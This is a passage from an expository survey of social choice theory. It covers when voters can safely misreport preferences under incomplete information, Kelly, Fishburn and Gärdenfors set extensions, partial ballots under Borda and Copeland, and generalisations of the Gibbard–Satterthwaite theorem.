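In a particular election, new information can give a voter a reason to lie by ruling out the profiles where the lie would hurt her. It can also remove that reason by ruling out the profiles where the lie would help. When the sushi lover knows only that two colleagues dislike fish, no lie is safe. When she learns the same about a third colleague, reporting burgers first becomes safe. If she then learns how everyone else will vote, she keeps her reason to lie in 12 of the 48 possible profiles and loses it in the other 36. No other lie helps her in those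 36, because putting burgers first and the local restaurant last already helps burgers against the local restaurant as much as any ballot can. The theorem still holds, because one of the 12 profiles is enough to make the rule manipulable under full information.

Van Oostveen also studies what a voter loses by knowing less. A voter with partial information may have no safe lie at a profile where full information would let her gain, or her safe lies may all bring her less than the best lie would. Under Borda, with at least four voters and five alternatives, this can happen to a voter who knows only the top and bottom of every other ballot. It cannot happen if she knows enough to work out the result of every ballot she might cast.

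### Comparing the lie with the actual winner

Endriss and colleagues use a different benchmark in their definition for single-winner rules. Let b be the actual profile, including voter i's honest ballot, so F(b) is the winner if she is honest. They compare F(b) with the result of her lie at every profile she considers possible. The lie must never lead to a worse result than F(b), and must lead to a better one at one or more of these profiles. Berzi and colleagues instead compare the result of the lie at each profile with the result of honesty at the same profile.

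The two tests agree if the voter knows who will win when she votes honestly, because honest voting then elects F(b) at every profile in her information set. This is why Endriss and colleagues' lemma about more informative announcements requires both announcements to reveal the winner.

Without this requirement, the lemma fails even for a dictatorship. Suppose voter 2 is the dictator, and voter 1, who knows nothing about voter 2's ballot, ranks voter 2's favourite last. If voter 1 submits a false ballot, the result cannot be worse for her than F(b), which is her worst outcome. At some of the profiles she considers possible, the result is better, because voter 2 has a different favourite there. Her lie therefore counts as a manipulation, although her ballot has no effect and the apparent gain comes entirely from the change in voter 2's ballot. Under full information, the lie no longer counts,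 so more information has made the rule strategy-proof.

The comparison is also impractical, since a voter who does not know F(b) cannot make it. Endriss and colleagues do not seem to rely on it when the winner is unknown. To prove that k-approval resists manipulation by voters who know only the majority graph, they find a profile at which the voter's honest ballot would elect her favourite and the misreport would elect her last choice. They thus show harm by comparing the two ballots at the same profile. Reijngoud and Endriss include this same-profile comparison in their definition, so their version of the lemma does not require the announcements to reveal the winner.

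### Three verdicts on a rule

For any rule F, extension rule E and information function profile Ω, Berzi and colleagues distinguish three possible verdicts, exactly one of which is true:

- **F is strategy-proof even under full information.** The top cycle gets this verdict under Kelly's extension, whatever voters know.
- **F is manipulable under full information but not under Ω.** Negative plurality with three voters and four alternatives is an example under Kelly's extension if voters know only the outcome. The voter who considered reporting abdc had no safe lie, but she would have had one if she had known that the other two ranked a and d last.
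- **F is manipulable under Ω.** Plurality with four voters and three alternatives is an example, again with Kelly's extension and outcome information. A voter with the ranking cab who learns that b would win alone can safely vote for a.

A rule that is manipulable under Ω is also manipulable under full information, because full information is at least as informative as any Ω. Berzi and colleagues determine whether Borda, plurality and negative plurality are manipulable or strategy-proof under Kelly's extension with outcome information. Their revised paper, *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025), adds the Copeland rule.

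Election organisers can use the verdict to judge whether secrecy can help. In the first case, they can publish every ballot in advance without giving anyone a reason to lie, at least under the chosen extension. In the second, limiting voters to Ω removes every safe lie that fuller information would allow. In the third, safe lies remain even if everything beyond Ω is kept secret, so the organisers would have to reveal less or change the rule.

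This protection covers voters who know what Ω describes and those who know less in the sense of the theorem. It may not cover voters with a different kind of information. For example, a rule might be strategy-proof for voters who know only the outcome, while a voter who does not know the outcome but has seen two of her colleagues' ballots could still lie safely.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a resolute rule with at least three alternatives can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship or some alternative can never win. For other such rules, the best a designer can hope for is immunity to manipulation under the information Ω allows, which lasts only as long as voters learn nothing more.

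## What changes when incomplete rankings are completed

Whether a lie counts as manipulation depends on which sets of alternatives the voter can compare, and Kelly's extension leaves many pairs of sets unranked. A voter may be able to rank some of these pairs after learning, for instance, that a fair draw will break any tie. Ranking more pairs can only give the voter more reasons to lie, with one exception involving ties. Voters may also be unable to rank all the individual alternatives. These gaps are harder to deal with because they also affect what counts as an honest ballot.

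### Comparing more pairs of sets

Suppose an extension rule E′ keeps every comparison that another extension rule E makes and never ranks two different sets as equally good. Berzi and colleagues prove that every social choice rule manipulable relative to E and Ω is then also manipulable relative to E′ and Ω.

The proof starts with a misreport that is safe under E. At every profile in the voter's information set, the misreport's result is at least as good as the honest result under E, and therefore also under E′. At one or more of these profiles, the misreport's result is strictly better under E, so the two sets of winners differ. Since E′ never ties different sets, the misreport's result is also strictly better there under E′. The misreport is therefore safe under E′.

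A voter who learns to compare more sets keeps every safe lie she had. This theorem holds at every level of information, because the voter, the lie and the information set stay the same throughout. The theorem about information is weaker in one respect, since it allows a better-informed voter to lose her reason to lie in a particular election.

Manipulability therefore never decreases from Kelly's extension to Fishburn's to Gärdenfors's, and it sometimes increases. For example, negative plurality can become manipulable when Fishburn's extension replaces Kelly's, even though voters still know only the outcome.

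It can grow further under a strict completion, which ranks every pair of different sets without ties. Leximin and leximax are both strict completions of Gärdenfors's extension: whenever it ranks X above Y, so do they. Leximin compares the sets from the worst alternative up and ranks X higher because, at the first difference, either Y has the worse alternative or Y runs out first. Leximax compares them from the best alternative down and ranks X higher because, at the first difference, either X has the better alternative or X runs out first.

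The Condorcet rule is strategy-proof under Gärdenfors but not under either completion. In the earlier example with the rankings abc, bca and cab, a leximin voter with the ranking abc gains as a pessimist does, by making b win alone. If the other two ballots are instead bac and cba, an honest abc ballot elects b alone, and a leximax voter gains by reporting acb, which creates a cycle and elects {a, b, c}.

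Almost no rule is strategy-proof under every strict completion of Fishburn's extension. If a voter can change the winners from X to Y by lying, and the extension does not rank the two sets, then some completion ranks Y above X. A rule that is strategy-proof under every completion must therefore make the honest result at least as good, under Fishburn's extension itself, as any result the voter could get by lying. This is Ching and Zhou's requirement, and only dictatorships and constant rules meet it. Any other rule that is strategy-proof under Fishburn's extension is so only because the extension leaves some pairs of sets unranked.

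### Why ties between sets matter

An optimist's ranking of sets keeps every weak preference in Kelly's extension, because if each member of X is at least as good as every member of Y, then X's best member is at least as good as Y's best. But it turns some strict preferences into ties, and the theorem then fails.

Suppose there are three alternatives and voter 1 alone decides the outcome. If she reports abc, the winners are {a, b}. If she reports anything else, her top alternative wins alone. If her true ranking is abc, she gains under Kelly by reporting acb, because {a} is better than {a, b}. This misreport is safe even if she knows nothing about the other voters, because their ballots have no effect. But an optimist never gains by lying under this rule, because an honest ballot always puts her favourite among the winners.

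A similar rule is a counterexample to the theorem for pessimists. It elects {a, b} if voter 1 reports acb or cab, and {b} otherwise. If voter 1's true ranking is abc, she gains under Kelly by reporting acb, since {a, b} is better than {b}. A pessimist can't gain by misreporting, because one who prefers a to b is indifferent between the two sets, and one who prefers b to a already gets {b} by being honest.

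No rule can avoid both at once. If X is better than Y under Kelly, it is also better under Fishburn. Whenever X is better than Y under Fishburn, at least one of the optimist and the pessimist strictly prefers X, and neither prefers Y.

This also holds under incomplete information, because a misreport that is safe under Kelly never hurts an optimist or a pessimist at any profile in the information set, and strictly helps at least one of them at some profile. So if neither can manipulate a rule given Ω, the rule is also strategy-proof under Kelly given Ω.

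The condition about ties can be weakened, because the proof requires only that E′ never turn a strict preference under E into a tie. A voter who expects a fair draw and has definite utilities may be indifferent between {b} and {a, c}, but she strictly prefers X to Y whenever Fishburn's extension ranks X strictly above Y. Any rule that is manipulable under Kelly or Fishburn is therefore manipulable by such voters with the same information, whatever their utilities. This does not hold for Gärdenfors' extension, because a fair draw can reverse some of its comparisons.

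### Voters who do not rank everything

Many real ballots are incomplete. In Dublin North in Ireland's 1992 general election, the median voter ranked four of the 12 candidates and only 8.3% of voters ranked them all (Narodytska and Walsh 2014, *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*).

*Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons a ranking can have gaps. The voter may have a preference that nobody has asked her about yet, or she may find two alternatives impossible to compare, for example because she cares about several criteria. *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences* (Kruger and Terzopoulou, 2020) describes a traveller who prefers a seaside hotel to a city hotel in summer, and the city hotel to a mountain hotel in winter. She would never visit the seaside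 in winter or the mountains in summer, so comparing the seaside and mountain hotels makes no sense to her.

If the missing preferences exist, one can consider every completion of the ballots and ask which alternatives win in all of them and which in at least one. For the traveller, a completion would invent an opinion. The alternative is a rule that handles partial ballots directly. Narodytska and Walsh describe three ways to do this under Borda:

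- **Rounding up:** the alternatives on the ballot get their usual points and the rest get none.
- **Rounding down:** the last alternative on the ballot gets one point, the one above it two, and so on, while the rest get none. The Irish Green Party elects its chair this way.
- **Averaging:** the alternatives on the ballot get their usual points and the rest share the remaining points equally. This gives each alternative its average score over all completions of the ballot.

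The choice affects whether voting honestly is in a voter's interest. Suppose voter 1 prefers a to both b and c but cannot compare b with c. She knows that the only other voter ranks a in second place, so the other ballot is bac or cab.

| Voter 1's ballot | Winners if the other ballot is bac | Winners if it is cab |
|---|---|---|
| abc | {a, b} | {a} |
| acb | {a} | {a, c} |
| only a, rounded up | {a} | {a} |
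| only a, averaged | {a} | {a} |
| only a, rounded down | {a, b} | {a, c} |

If the rule requires complete ballots, voter 1 has two that agree with her preferences. The better choice for her depends on the other voter's ballot, so she faces a strategic decision even though both of her options are honest. "Honesty is always best" could then mean that every such ballot is best, or only that one of them is.

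If the rule accepts partial ballots, her truthful ballot lists only a. With rounding up or averaging, that ballot makes a the sole winner whether the other ballot is bac or cab. With rounding down, she can do better by falsely ranking b over c. Reporting abc doesn't change the result if the other ballot is bac, and it changes the result from {a, c} to {a} if the other ballot is cab, so it is a safe misreport.

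Rounding up has the opposite weakness. If a voter whose true ranking is abc lists only a, hiding her preference for b over c, she does better in the first case and no worse in the second. According to a history that Narodytska and Walsh quote, the French Academy dropped the Borda count partly because its members had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists.

### When short ballots create new opportunities

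Narodytska and Walsh conclude that under Borda and Copeland, manipulators who may submit partial ballots can sometimes elect a candidate whom they could not elect with complete ones. They find that this does not happen under the single transferable vote (Hare's rule when there is one winner). They assume that the manipulators know all the other ballots and that ties go to the manipulators' candidate.

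Their three-candidate Borda example contains an arithmetic error, but a four-candidate example illustrates the point. Suppose three voters report abpc, bcpa and capb, and a fourth wants p to win. Without the fourth ballot, a, b and c have 5 points each and p has 3. Any complete ballot with p first raises p to 6 but also gives 2 points to the candidate ranked second, who wins with 7. If the fourth voter lists only p, rounding up leaves the others at 5, so p wins outright with 6. Under averaging, all four tie at 6.

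Rounding down is different, although Narodytska and Walsh include it among the methods that allow more manipulation. If a ballot lists k candidates with p first, p leads the second by one point, the third by two, and every unlisted candidate by k. Adding the missing candidates at the bottom in any order leaves p's lead over the listed candidates unchanged and never reduces its lead over the others. A complete ballot can therefore help p at least as much as a partial one.

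One version of the Copeland rule treats unlisted candidates as tied for last. Suppose the other three ballots are abcp, bcap and pcab. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one, and p loses to all three by the same margin. A ballot that lists only p ties p with each rival and leaves the cycle unchanged. All four candidates then have a score (wins minus losses) of 0, and the tie-break elects p. A complete ballot must also rank a, b and c, so it cannot support all three majorities in the cycle or oppose them all. Some candidate therefore keeps its win while its loss becomes a draw, and its score of 1 puts it ahead of p.

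Under the single transferable vote, a partial ballot stops counting once all the candidates on it have been eliminated. Suppose a voter helps to elect p by casting an untruthful partial ballot. The voter can complete the ballot without changing the winner by adding p at the end, if p is missing, and then everyone else in any order. If p was already on the ballot, the count never reaches the additions, because p is never eliminated. If p was missing, p gains a vote at the point where the ballot would have stopped counting. The other candidates' totals stay the same, so they are eliminated in the same order and p still wins.

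This proof relies on full information, because the liar has to know which candidate to add. With incomplete information, the same partial ballot might elect p at one profile and a different candidate at another, and there may be no single way to complete the ballot that works for both. The equivalence may therefore not hold for safe misreports.

### Omitting, adding and flipping comparisons

Kruger and Terzopoulou study voters whose true preferences may be incomplete, and distinguish three kinds of lie. A voter can omit a comparison she holds, add one she doesn't, or flip one by reporting b over a when she prefers a to b. A ballot may contain any comparisons that do not form a cycle, so a voter can rank a above b and b above c without comparing a with c. Their positional rules score each alternative on a ballot only by its place in that ballot's pattern of comparisons, and elect the alternatives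 with the highest total score across ballots.

The gap between x and y on a ballot is x's score minus y's. The main result is that a positional rule is immune to one kind of lie, or to a combination of kinds, if and only if a voter who prefers x to y can never widen the gap between x and y by telling such lies.

To see why a wider gap leads to manipulation, suppose two voters have the same preferences and a lie widens the gap from d to d′. Two other ballots are copies of their honest and false ballots with x and y swapped. If the two voters are honest, the total gap is 2d − d − d′, which is negative, so y is ahead. If both lie, it is 2d′ − d − d′, which is positive, so x is ahead. Further ballots on which x and y are level and far above everyone else ensure that only these two can win, so the lie changes the winner from y to x. Conversely, if no lie widens a gap, x can't overtake y or draw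 level with it.

The result does not depend on how voters compare sets of winners, so completing their rankings of sets makes no difference. Kruger and Terzopoulou prove it both for a test that compares only single winners and for a very broad one that counts a lie as profitable if some winner after the lie is better than some winner before it, unless both candidates win in both cases. However, the theorem allows any number of voters and lets like-minded voters lie together, so a rule that fails the test may still be safe in a small committee.

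They apply the test to four scoring methods:

| Method | An alternative's score | Kinds of lie it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | the number of alternatives the voter ranks below it | none |
| Veto | 1 if the voter ranks anything below it, otherwise 0 | addition |
| Cumulative | 1 plus the scores of all alternatives ranked below it, or 0 if there are none | omission |
| Stepwise | one more than any alternative ranked below it, but equal if both are in a loop of comparisons | addition and flipping |

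Cumulative scoring prevents manipulation by omission because a's score already includes b's whenever the voter prefers a to b, so leaving out other comparisons can only shrink a's lead over b. Stepwise scoring ignores the direction of comparisons when identifying loops, so it treats a complete ranking of three or more alternatives as one large loop and gives them all the same score. If every voter has and reports a complete ranking, every alternative wins.

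When there are at least three alternatives, any positional rule that is immune to flipping must give every place the same score. Flipping can turn a complete ranking into any other, so the score gap between two neighbouring places in the honest ranking must be at least as large as the gap between any two places. The gap between first and second is therefore at least the gap between first and third, so second place cannot score more than third. The gap between second and third is also at least the gap between first and third, so first place cannot score more than second. The largest gap is then zero or less, so all places score the same.

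Two impossibility theorems follow. The rule that always elects every alternative is the only one immune to both omission and flipping, and it is also the only one immune to both omission and addition.

The proof for omission and flipping starts with a partial ballot that ranks x above y. A voter could reach this ballot by omitting comparisons from a complete ballot, where the gap between x and y is zero, so the gap on the partial ballot cannot be positive. She could also omit everything and submit a blank ballot, where the gap is again zero, so the gap on the partial ballot cannot be negative. For omission and addition, the gap between x and y must be the same on every ballot that ranks x above y, because a voter can get from one such ballot to another by omitting and adding comparisons. By symmetry, this gap is the same number g for every pair. On the ballot abc, the gap between a and c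 is g, but it is also the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, which is 2g, so g is zero. In both proofs, alternatives that the voter does not compare also get equal scores, because she could have reached the ballot from one that ranks them in either order, and omitting that comparison must not widen the gap.

### Impossibility theorems for partial preferences

If a fully informed voter can manipulate a rule when ballots must be complete, they can still do so when incomplete ballots are allowed, because everyone may still submit a complete ballot. A voter with less information may lose that ability, because the other voters now have more ballots to choose from, and one of these may make a previously safe lie risky.

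*Strategic voting when aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2006) proves a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for rules that may elect several alternatives. If there are at least two voters and three alternatives, and every non-empty set of alternatives wins at some profile, any strategy-proof rule has a weak dictator, or nominator. With partial preferences, a voter's top alternatives are those she ranks nothing above.

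Their definition of strategy-proofness requires more than that no voter clearly gains by misreporting. If a voter's change of ballot removes a from the winners, the change must have lowered a relative to at least one winner under the new ballot and must not have raised it relative to any other. Suppose voters 1 and 3 prefer c to a and can't compare b with either. If voter 2 submits a blank ballot, omninomination and the Pareto rule both elect {a, b, c}. If voter 2 reports cab, both elect {b, c}. Both rules fail the test because a drops out although voter 2 has raised it above b. Yet none of the Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors extensions says which of {a, b, c} and {b, c} a cab voter prefers. Such a voter might gain from a blank ballot if a fair draw breaks ties and she likes a nearly as much as c, so there is a reason for the test, but it also excludes rules that many other definitions accept.

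Pini, Rossi and colleagues show in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* that other classical impossibility results, such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining individual rankings into a collective one, still hold when preferences contain incomparable alternatives.

Reffgen (2011), in *Generalizing the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, proves that the theorem still holds for a class of partial preferences when the rule names a single winner. Reffgen also strengthens the theorem by showing that, under any non-dictatorial rule that lets every alternative win at some profile, some voter can get her best or second-best alternative by manipulating. A further version covers rules that elect sets of a fixed size, and all three results extend to countably infinite sets of alternatives.

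Strategy-proofness is easier to achieve when the ballot limits what voters can express. *Preference Aggregation over Restricted Ballot Languages* (Endriss, Pini and colleagues) shows that it is sometimes possible when voters' preferences and the ballots differ in form. In approval voting, for example, voters mark any number of candidates and the candidate with the most marks wins. Suppose a voter only divides the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable. Her truthful ballot marks exactly the acceptable ones. Any other ballot takes a mark from an acceptable candidate or gives one to an unacceptable candidate, so lying cannot help her. A voter who also has a favourite among the acceptable candidates may still gain by marking only that one.

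## Single-winner rules: how little information suffices for manipulation

A voter can compare any two winners under a resolute rule, so whether she has a safe lie depends only on the rule and on what she knows. The results below assume complete ballots, at least three alternatives and, unless stated otherwise, alphabetical tie-breaking. The number of voters, n, includes the one who considers lying.

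### No information

Under most familiar rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots might get a worse result from any lie than from voting honestly. Conitzer and colleagues state this for Borda, for all positional rules if there are at least 6(m−2) other voters, and for all rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

Suppose a rule elects Condorcet winners and the number of voters, n, is odd. Any false ranking puts some alternative y above an alternative x that the voter prefers to y. If half of the other voters rank x first and y second, and the other half rank y first and x second, then x and y both beat every other alternative, and the voter's own ballot decides between them. The false ranking therefore elects y, when a truthful one would have elected x.

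When n is even, one of the other voters is left over after the rest split equally. Reijngoud and Endriss choose this voter's ballot to suit the alphabetical tie-break. If x comes before y, the leftover voter ranks y first and x second. An honest ballot then produces a tie that x wins, while a dishonest one gives y a majority. If y comes before x, the leftover voter ranks x first and y second, so an honest ballot gives x a majority and a dishonest one produces a tie that y wins.

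This proof covers Copeland and maximin, but it assumes that when x and y tie, one of them wins. Reijngoud and Endriss refute the more general claim with a rule for four voters and three alternatives. The rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the alternative voter 1 ranks last. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is abc and the others report abc, bac and bac. Then a and b tie, so there is no Condorcet winner, and c wins if voter 1 votes honestly. If voter 1 reports acb instead, b wins, which voter 1 prefers to c.

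This lie is safe even for a voter who knows nothing about the other votes, because it affects only the contest between b and c. If a would have won, it still does. If b would have won, it either remains the Condorcet winner or wins because voter 1 has now ranked it last. If c would have won, the lie cannot make the outcome worse. Nobody would propose such a rule, but it shows that ignorance of other voters' preferences does not always prevent manipulation.

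For positional rules, the same split between x and y works if the other voters can also keep everything else from winning. Reijngoud and Endriss show that 2m−2 voters in total are enough. Some such condition is necessary. Suppose two voters use negative plurality to choose among a, b, c and d, and voter 1's true ranking is bcad. Voter 1 considers reporting bcda, which ranks a last instead of d.

| Voter 2's last place | Result if voter 1 is honest | Result if voter 1 lies |
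|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| b | a | c |
| c | a | b |
| d | a | b |

Voter 1 never does worse with this lie and usually does better. Two voters can rank at most two alternatives last, so at least two always tie for the win. Since d loses every tie, it can't win, and voter 1 gains nothing by honestly ranking it last.

### Knowing who will win

Reijngoud and Endriss prove that outcome information, which counts the voter's own ballot, is enough for a voter to manipulate every unanimous positional rule (one with w₁ > w₂) when there are at least three alternatives and four voters.

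As in the earlier Borda example, a voter whose ranking starts cab learns that b will win and reports a ballot that starts acb. Only candidate a can gain from this lie, so it is safe if there is at least one profile where it helps.

To construct one when n is even, let one other voter's ballot start bca. Divide the remaining n−2 voters into k = (n−2)/2 pairs, each with one ballot that starts abc and one that starts bac. The scores are as follows.

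| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | k(w₁+w₂) + w₂ + w₃ | k(w₁+w₂) + w₁ + w₃ | 2kw₃ + w₁ + w₂ |
| Lie | k(w₁+w₂) + w₁ + w₃ | k(w₁+w₂) + w₁ + w₃ | 2kw₃ + 2w₂ |

If she votes honestly, b leads a by w₁ − w₂ and c by at least w₁ − w₃, so b wins. If she lies, a ties with b and wins the tie-break. When n is odd, the same happens with (n−3)/2 such pairs and two more ballots, one starting cba and the other bac.

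Endriss and colleagues use similar swaps for other rules. Under Copeland and maximin, a voter can safely swap her top two alternatives if neither is the expected winner, because the swap changes only the contest between those two. Under k-approval with k ≤ m−2, she can swap the alternatives in places k and k+1 if she ranks the expected winner below both.

*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2022) defines the same property in terms of regret. An honest voter sees the result and works out which ballots the others might have cast. She regrets her honesty if another ballot would have done at least as well in all these cases and better in at least one. A rule never causes such regret if and only if it is strategy-proof under outcome information.

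They show that a large class of rules that elect Condorcet winners can cause regret. In the earlier example with rankings abc, bca and cab, one voter always ranks the winner last. If c wins, the abc voter can make b the Condorcet winner by reporting bac, and she risks nothing because c is already her worst result. The same argument applies if a or b wins.

With more alternatives, the argument requires that if a voter only reorders the alternatives above the winner on her ballot, no alternative she ranks below the winner can replace it. Copeland, maximin and four other well-known rules meet this condition, so the theorem shows that they are manipulable under outcome information. It does not cover elections with two voters, or with four voters and three alternatives.

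Rules that use only first choices do no better. Suppose a fully informed voter could change the winner from x to y by naming a false favourite. Another voter with the same true favourite, but who ranks x last, would also elect x by voting honestly. Once she knows this, no lie can give her a worse result, and the lie that elects y gives her a better one. Arribillaga and colleagues conclude that such a rule is strategy-proof under outcome information only if it is strategy-proof under full information. When three or more alternatives can win, only dictatorships meet this condition.

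### Rules that withstand outcome information

Negative plurality is the main exception among familiar rules. Suppose w is the expected winner and z is the voter's last choice. If she moves her last place from z to some alternative other than w, only z benefits, so either w still wins or z does. She can get a better result only by ranking w last. But the others may have given at least one last place to every alternative except w and z. In that case, w wins if she is honest, and z wins if she ranks w last.

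The n−1 other voters can produce this profile if n−1 ≥ m−2. Reijngoud and Endriss proved immunity for n ≥ 2m−2, and Arribillaga and colleagues show that it holds exactly when n ≥ m−1. With fewer voters, a voter can manipulate with a lie like the one in the two-voter election. If one fixed voter's ranking, rather than alphabetical order, breaks ties, negative plurality is immune for any number of voters.

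Arribillaga and colleagues also study a rule they call maxmin (unrelated to maximin), which, unlike negative plurality, is Pareto optimal. It elects the alternative whose lowest place on any ballot is highest. If everyone prefers x to y, then x's lowest place is higher than y's, so y cannot win. With alphabetical tie-breaking, the rule is also anonymous, and it withstands outcome information exactly when n ≥ m−1 or n divides m−1. In a large electorate, however, every alternative is likely to come last on some ballot, in which case they all tie and the alphabetically first one wins.

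They also found an exception to the result for k-approval. The proof by Endriss and colleagues assumes that some voter can rank the winner below place k+1. No voter can do so when there are so few voters that they always unanimously approve some alternative. For k ≤ m−2 and at least three voters, k-approval with alphabetical tie-breaking is immune exactly when n(m−k) = m−1.

For example, suppose three voters each approve five of seven alternatives. Together they leave out at most six, so the winner always has all three votes. A voter can replace the winner with something she prefers only by withdrawing her approval from the winner. But the other two voters may have left out exactly the other four alternatives she approves, in which case withdrawing her approval would elect one of the two alternatives she had left out.

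### Majority graphs

Reijngoud and Endriss show that, with at least ten voters, plurality is immune to manipulation by voters who know only the majority graph. Endriss and colleagues extend this to k-approval with k ≤ m−2 for sufficiently large electorates.

The idea is that two exactly opposite ballots cancel out in every pairwise contest, so adding them changes the scores but not the graph. Suppose a plurality voter's favourite is w and her last choice is w′. One can build a profile where deserting w elects w′:

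1. Start with ballots that produce the announced graph. David McGarvey proved that such ballots always exist.
2. Add many opposite pairs with w first on one ballot and w′ first on the other, until both have far more first places than anything else.
3. Adjust the gap with opposite pairs that have w or w′ first on one ballot and a third alternative first on the other. Stop when w wins by the smallest possible margin.

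The voter cannot rule out this profile, so voting for anyone but w is unsafe. The version for k-approval is more complicated and needs at least two places that earn no points, so it does not cover negative plurality, but opposite pairs also work for that rule. Each pair gives one last place to each of the two alternatives at its ends. With enough pairs, one can make w win while z, the voter's last choice, would overtake w with one fewer last place. The voter would therefore make z win by ranking another alternative last.

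Copeland is manipulable by a voter who knows the majority graph, because the graph determines the Copeland winner and so provides at least outcome information. The graph does not determine the Borda winner, but it can rule out an alternative. Borda scores are totals of pairwise support, so an alternative that loses every pairwise contest scores below average and cannot win.

Suppose voter 1's ranking is cba, three voters have abc and one has bca. The graph shows that c loses to both a and b, so voter 1 can safely report bca, which moves one point from c to b. When everyone votes truthfully, a and b each have 6 points and a wins the tie. Reporting bca gives b a seventh point, so b wins. Endriss and colleagues use a similar example to prove that Borda is manipulable.

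Maximin is manipulable too. If three voters have the rankings abc, bac and cba, b beats both rivals and wins. If voter 1 reports acb instead, c beats b, so each alternative loses one contest by two votes to one, and a wins the tie-break. A voter who knows only the graph can tell that this lie is safe, because b loses only one vote against c and c still loses to a, so c can at best tie with b and lose the tie-break. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the example to any odd number of voters, and Reijngoud and Endriss give an example for even numbers.

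Endriss and colleagues show that maximin is immune to manipulation at profiles where every alternative loses some pairwise contest. Their proof uses margins of up to six votes, and the result fails in very small elections. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, and a wins the resulting three-way tie. The bca voter can work out from the graph and her own ballot that the other two ballots are abc and cab. She can then safely report cba, which elects c instead of a.

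### When an announcement is as good as full information

Reijngoud and Endriss call a rule strongly computable from an announcement if a voter who hears it can always work out who would win for each ballot she might cast. The majority graph is enough to compute the Copeland winner, but Copeland is not strongly computable from it because the graph does not show whether one vote could reverse a pairwise contest. Copeland is strongly computable from the weighted majority graph. Positional rules are strongly computable from their scores, and anonymous rules from the number of ballots of each kind.

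They use this idea to generalise the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, and a resolute rule lets each of them win at some profile. If the rule is not a dictatorship and is strongly computable from an announcement, then voters who hear that announcement can manipulate the rule.

The proof starts from the original theorem, which guarantees a profile where a fully informed voter gains by lying. Suppose this voter hears only the announcement. Her honest vote leads to the same winner in every profile she still considers possible, including the actual one. Her lie also leads to a single winner across these profiles, and she prefers that winner, so lying helps in every case.

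Negative plurality thus becomes manipulable once the scores are public, although it is not manipulable under outcome information or the majority graph. Strong computability is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. For example, a plurality voter who knows only the winner cannot predict the effect of every ballot, but she may still be able to misreport her preferences safely.

### Pairwise counts

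Gori studies voters who know how many of the other voters prefer x to y for every pair of alternatives, which is equivalent to knowing the weighted majority graph. The generalised theorem covers Borda, Copeland and maximin because they are strongly computable from these counts, which plurality and Hare's rule are not.

An example in Gori's 2019 draft shows that knowing the pairwise counts can be enough to manipulate Hare's rule, which Nurmi had classed among the least vulnerable. One of the five voters, voter 1, has the ranking abc, and the counts leave the same three possible lists of the other four ballots as in the earlier example.

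| Other four ballots | Winner if voter 1 reports abc | Winner if voter 1 reports bca |
|---|---|---|
| acb, bca, bca, cba | b | b |
| abc, bca, cba, cba | c | b |
| bac, bca, cab, cba | b | b |

Voter 1 prefers b to c, so reporting bca is safe. The draft's main theorem is that, with three or more alternatives, no resolute rule is Pareto optimal, anonymous and strategy-proof for voters who know the pairwise counts. The theorem applies to plurality and Hare's rule with alphabetical tie-breaking.

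For three alternatives, the proof focuses on profiles with no two opposite ballots. Opposite ballots make the pairwise counts ambiguous, because replacing abc and cba with acb and bca leaves every count unchanged. Gori proves that without opposite ballots, the counts determine how many voters cast each ranking, though not who they were. Under an anonymous rule, this is enough for a voter to predict the result of any ballot they might cast. So on these profiles, an anonymous rule that is strategy-proof when voters know the pairwise counts is also strategy-proof when they have full information.

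The next step is to show, by induction on the number of voters, that such a rule has a dictator on these profiles. The two-voter case needs a direct check. With more voters, requiring two of them to always submit the same ballot gives a rule for one voter fewer, which has a dictator by induction. If the dictator is outside the pair, that voter also dictates the original rule. The only other possibility is that any two voters who submit the same ballot get their favourite.

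With four or more voters, this is impossible, because two could report abc while another two report bac. With three voters, take the rankings abc, bca and cab. If a wins, the bca voter can report cab and get c, which she prefers. Similar lies work if b or c wins, so the rule is not strategy-proof. There must therefore be a dictator. But if a dictator with the ballot abc and a voter with the ballot bac exchange ballots, the winner changes from a to b, which contradicts anonymity.

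The proof extends to more alternatives if every voter ranks the extra ones at the bottom in the same order. Pareto optimality prevents these from winning, and a voter can tell from the counts that everyone has ranked them this way.

Without anonymity, some Pareto-optimal rules that are not dictatorships are strategy-proof when voters know only the pairwise counts, as Gori proves in the published 2021 article. In one such rule for three voters, voter 1's favourite wins if voter 3 ranks a above b, and voter 2's favourite wins otherwise. Voters 1 and 2 cannot influence whose favourite counts, so they gain nothing by lying. Voter 3 can, but she cannot tell from the counts which of the other two cast which ballot. If switching from voter 1's favourite to voter 2's would help her, it would hurt her if those two ballots were swapped.

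A coalition can manipulate this rule. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings cab, bac and abc, so that c wins. If voters 2 and 3 form a coalition, voter 1 is the only voter outside it, so they can work out voter 1's entire ballot from the pairwise counts. If voter 3 then reports bac, b wins, which both of them prefer to c. The 2021 article also proves that, with three alternatives, every Pareto-optimal rule that coalitions with pairwise counts cannot manipulate is a dictatorship.

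In *Corrigendum to “Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information”* (2022), Gori replaces an incorrect lemma in that article (Lemma 20) and discusses how this affects the other results. The three-voter rule above and the 2019 proof of the anonymity theorem do not depend on the lemma. The coalition theorem is not in the 2019 draft, so that theorem is best read with the correction.

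The anonymity theorem does not cover negative plurality or k-approval with k ≥ 2, since neither is Pareto optimal, but a simple case shows that both are manipulable. If all the other voters rank the alternatives alphabetically, a voter whose ranking starts bac can tell this from the counts. She then knows that a would win a tie that includes b, and she can make b win by ranking a last.

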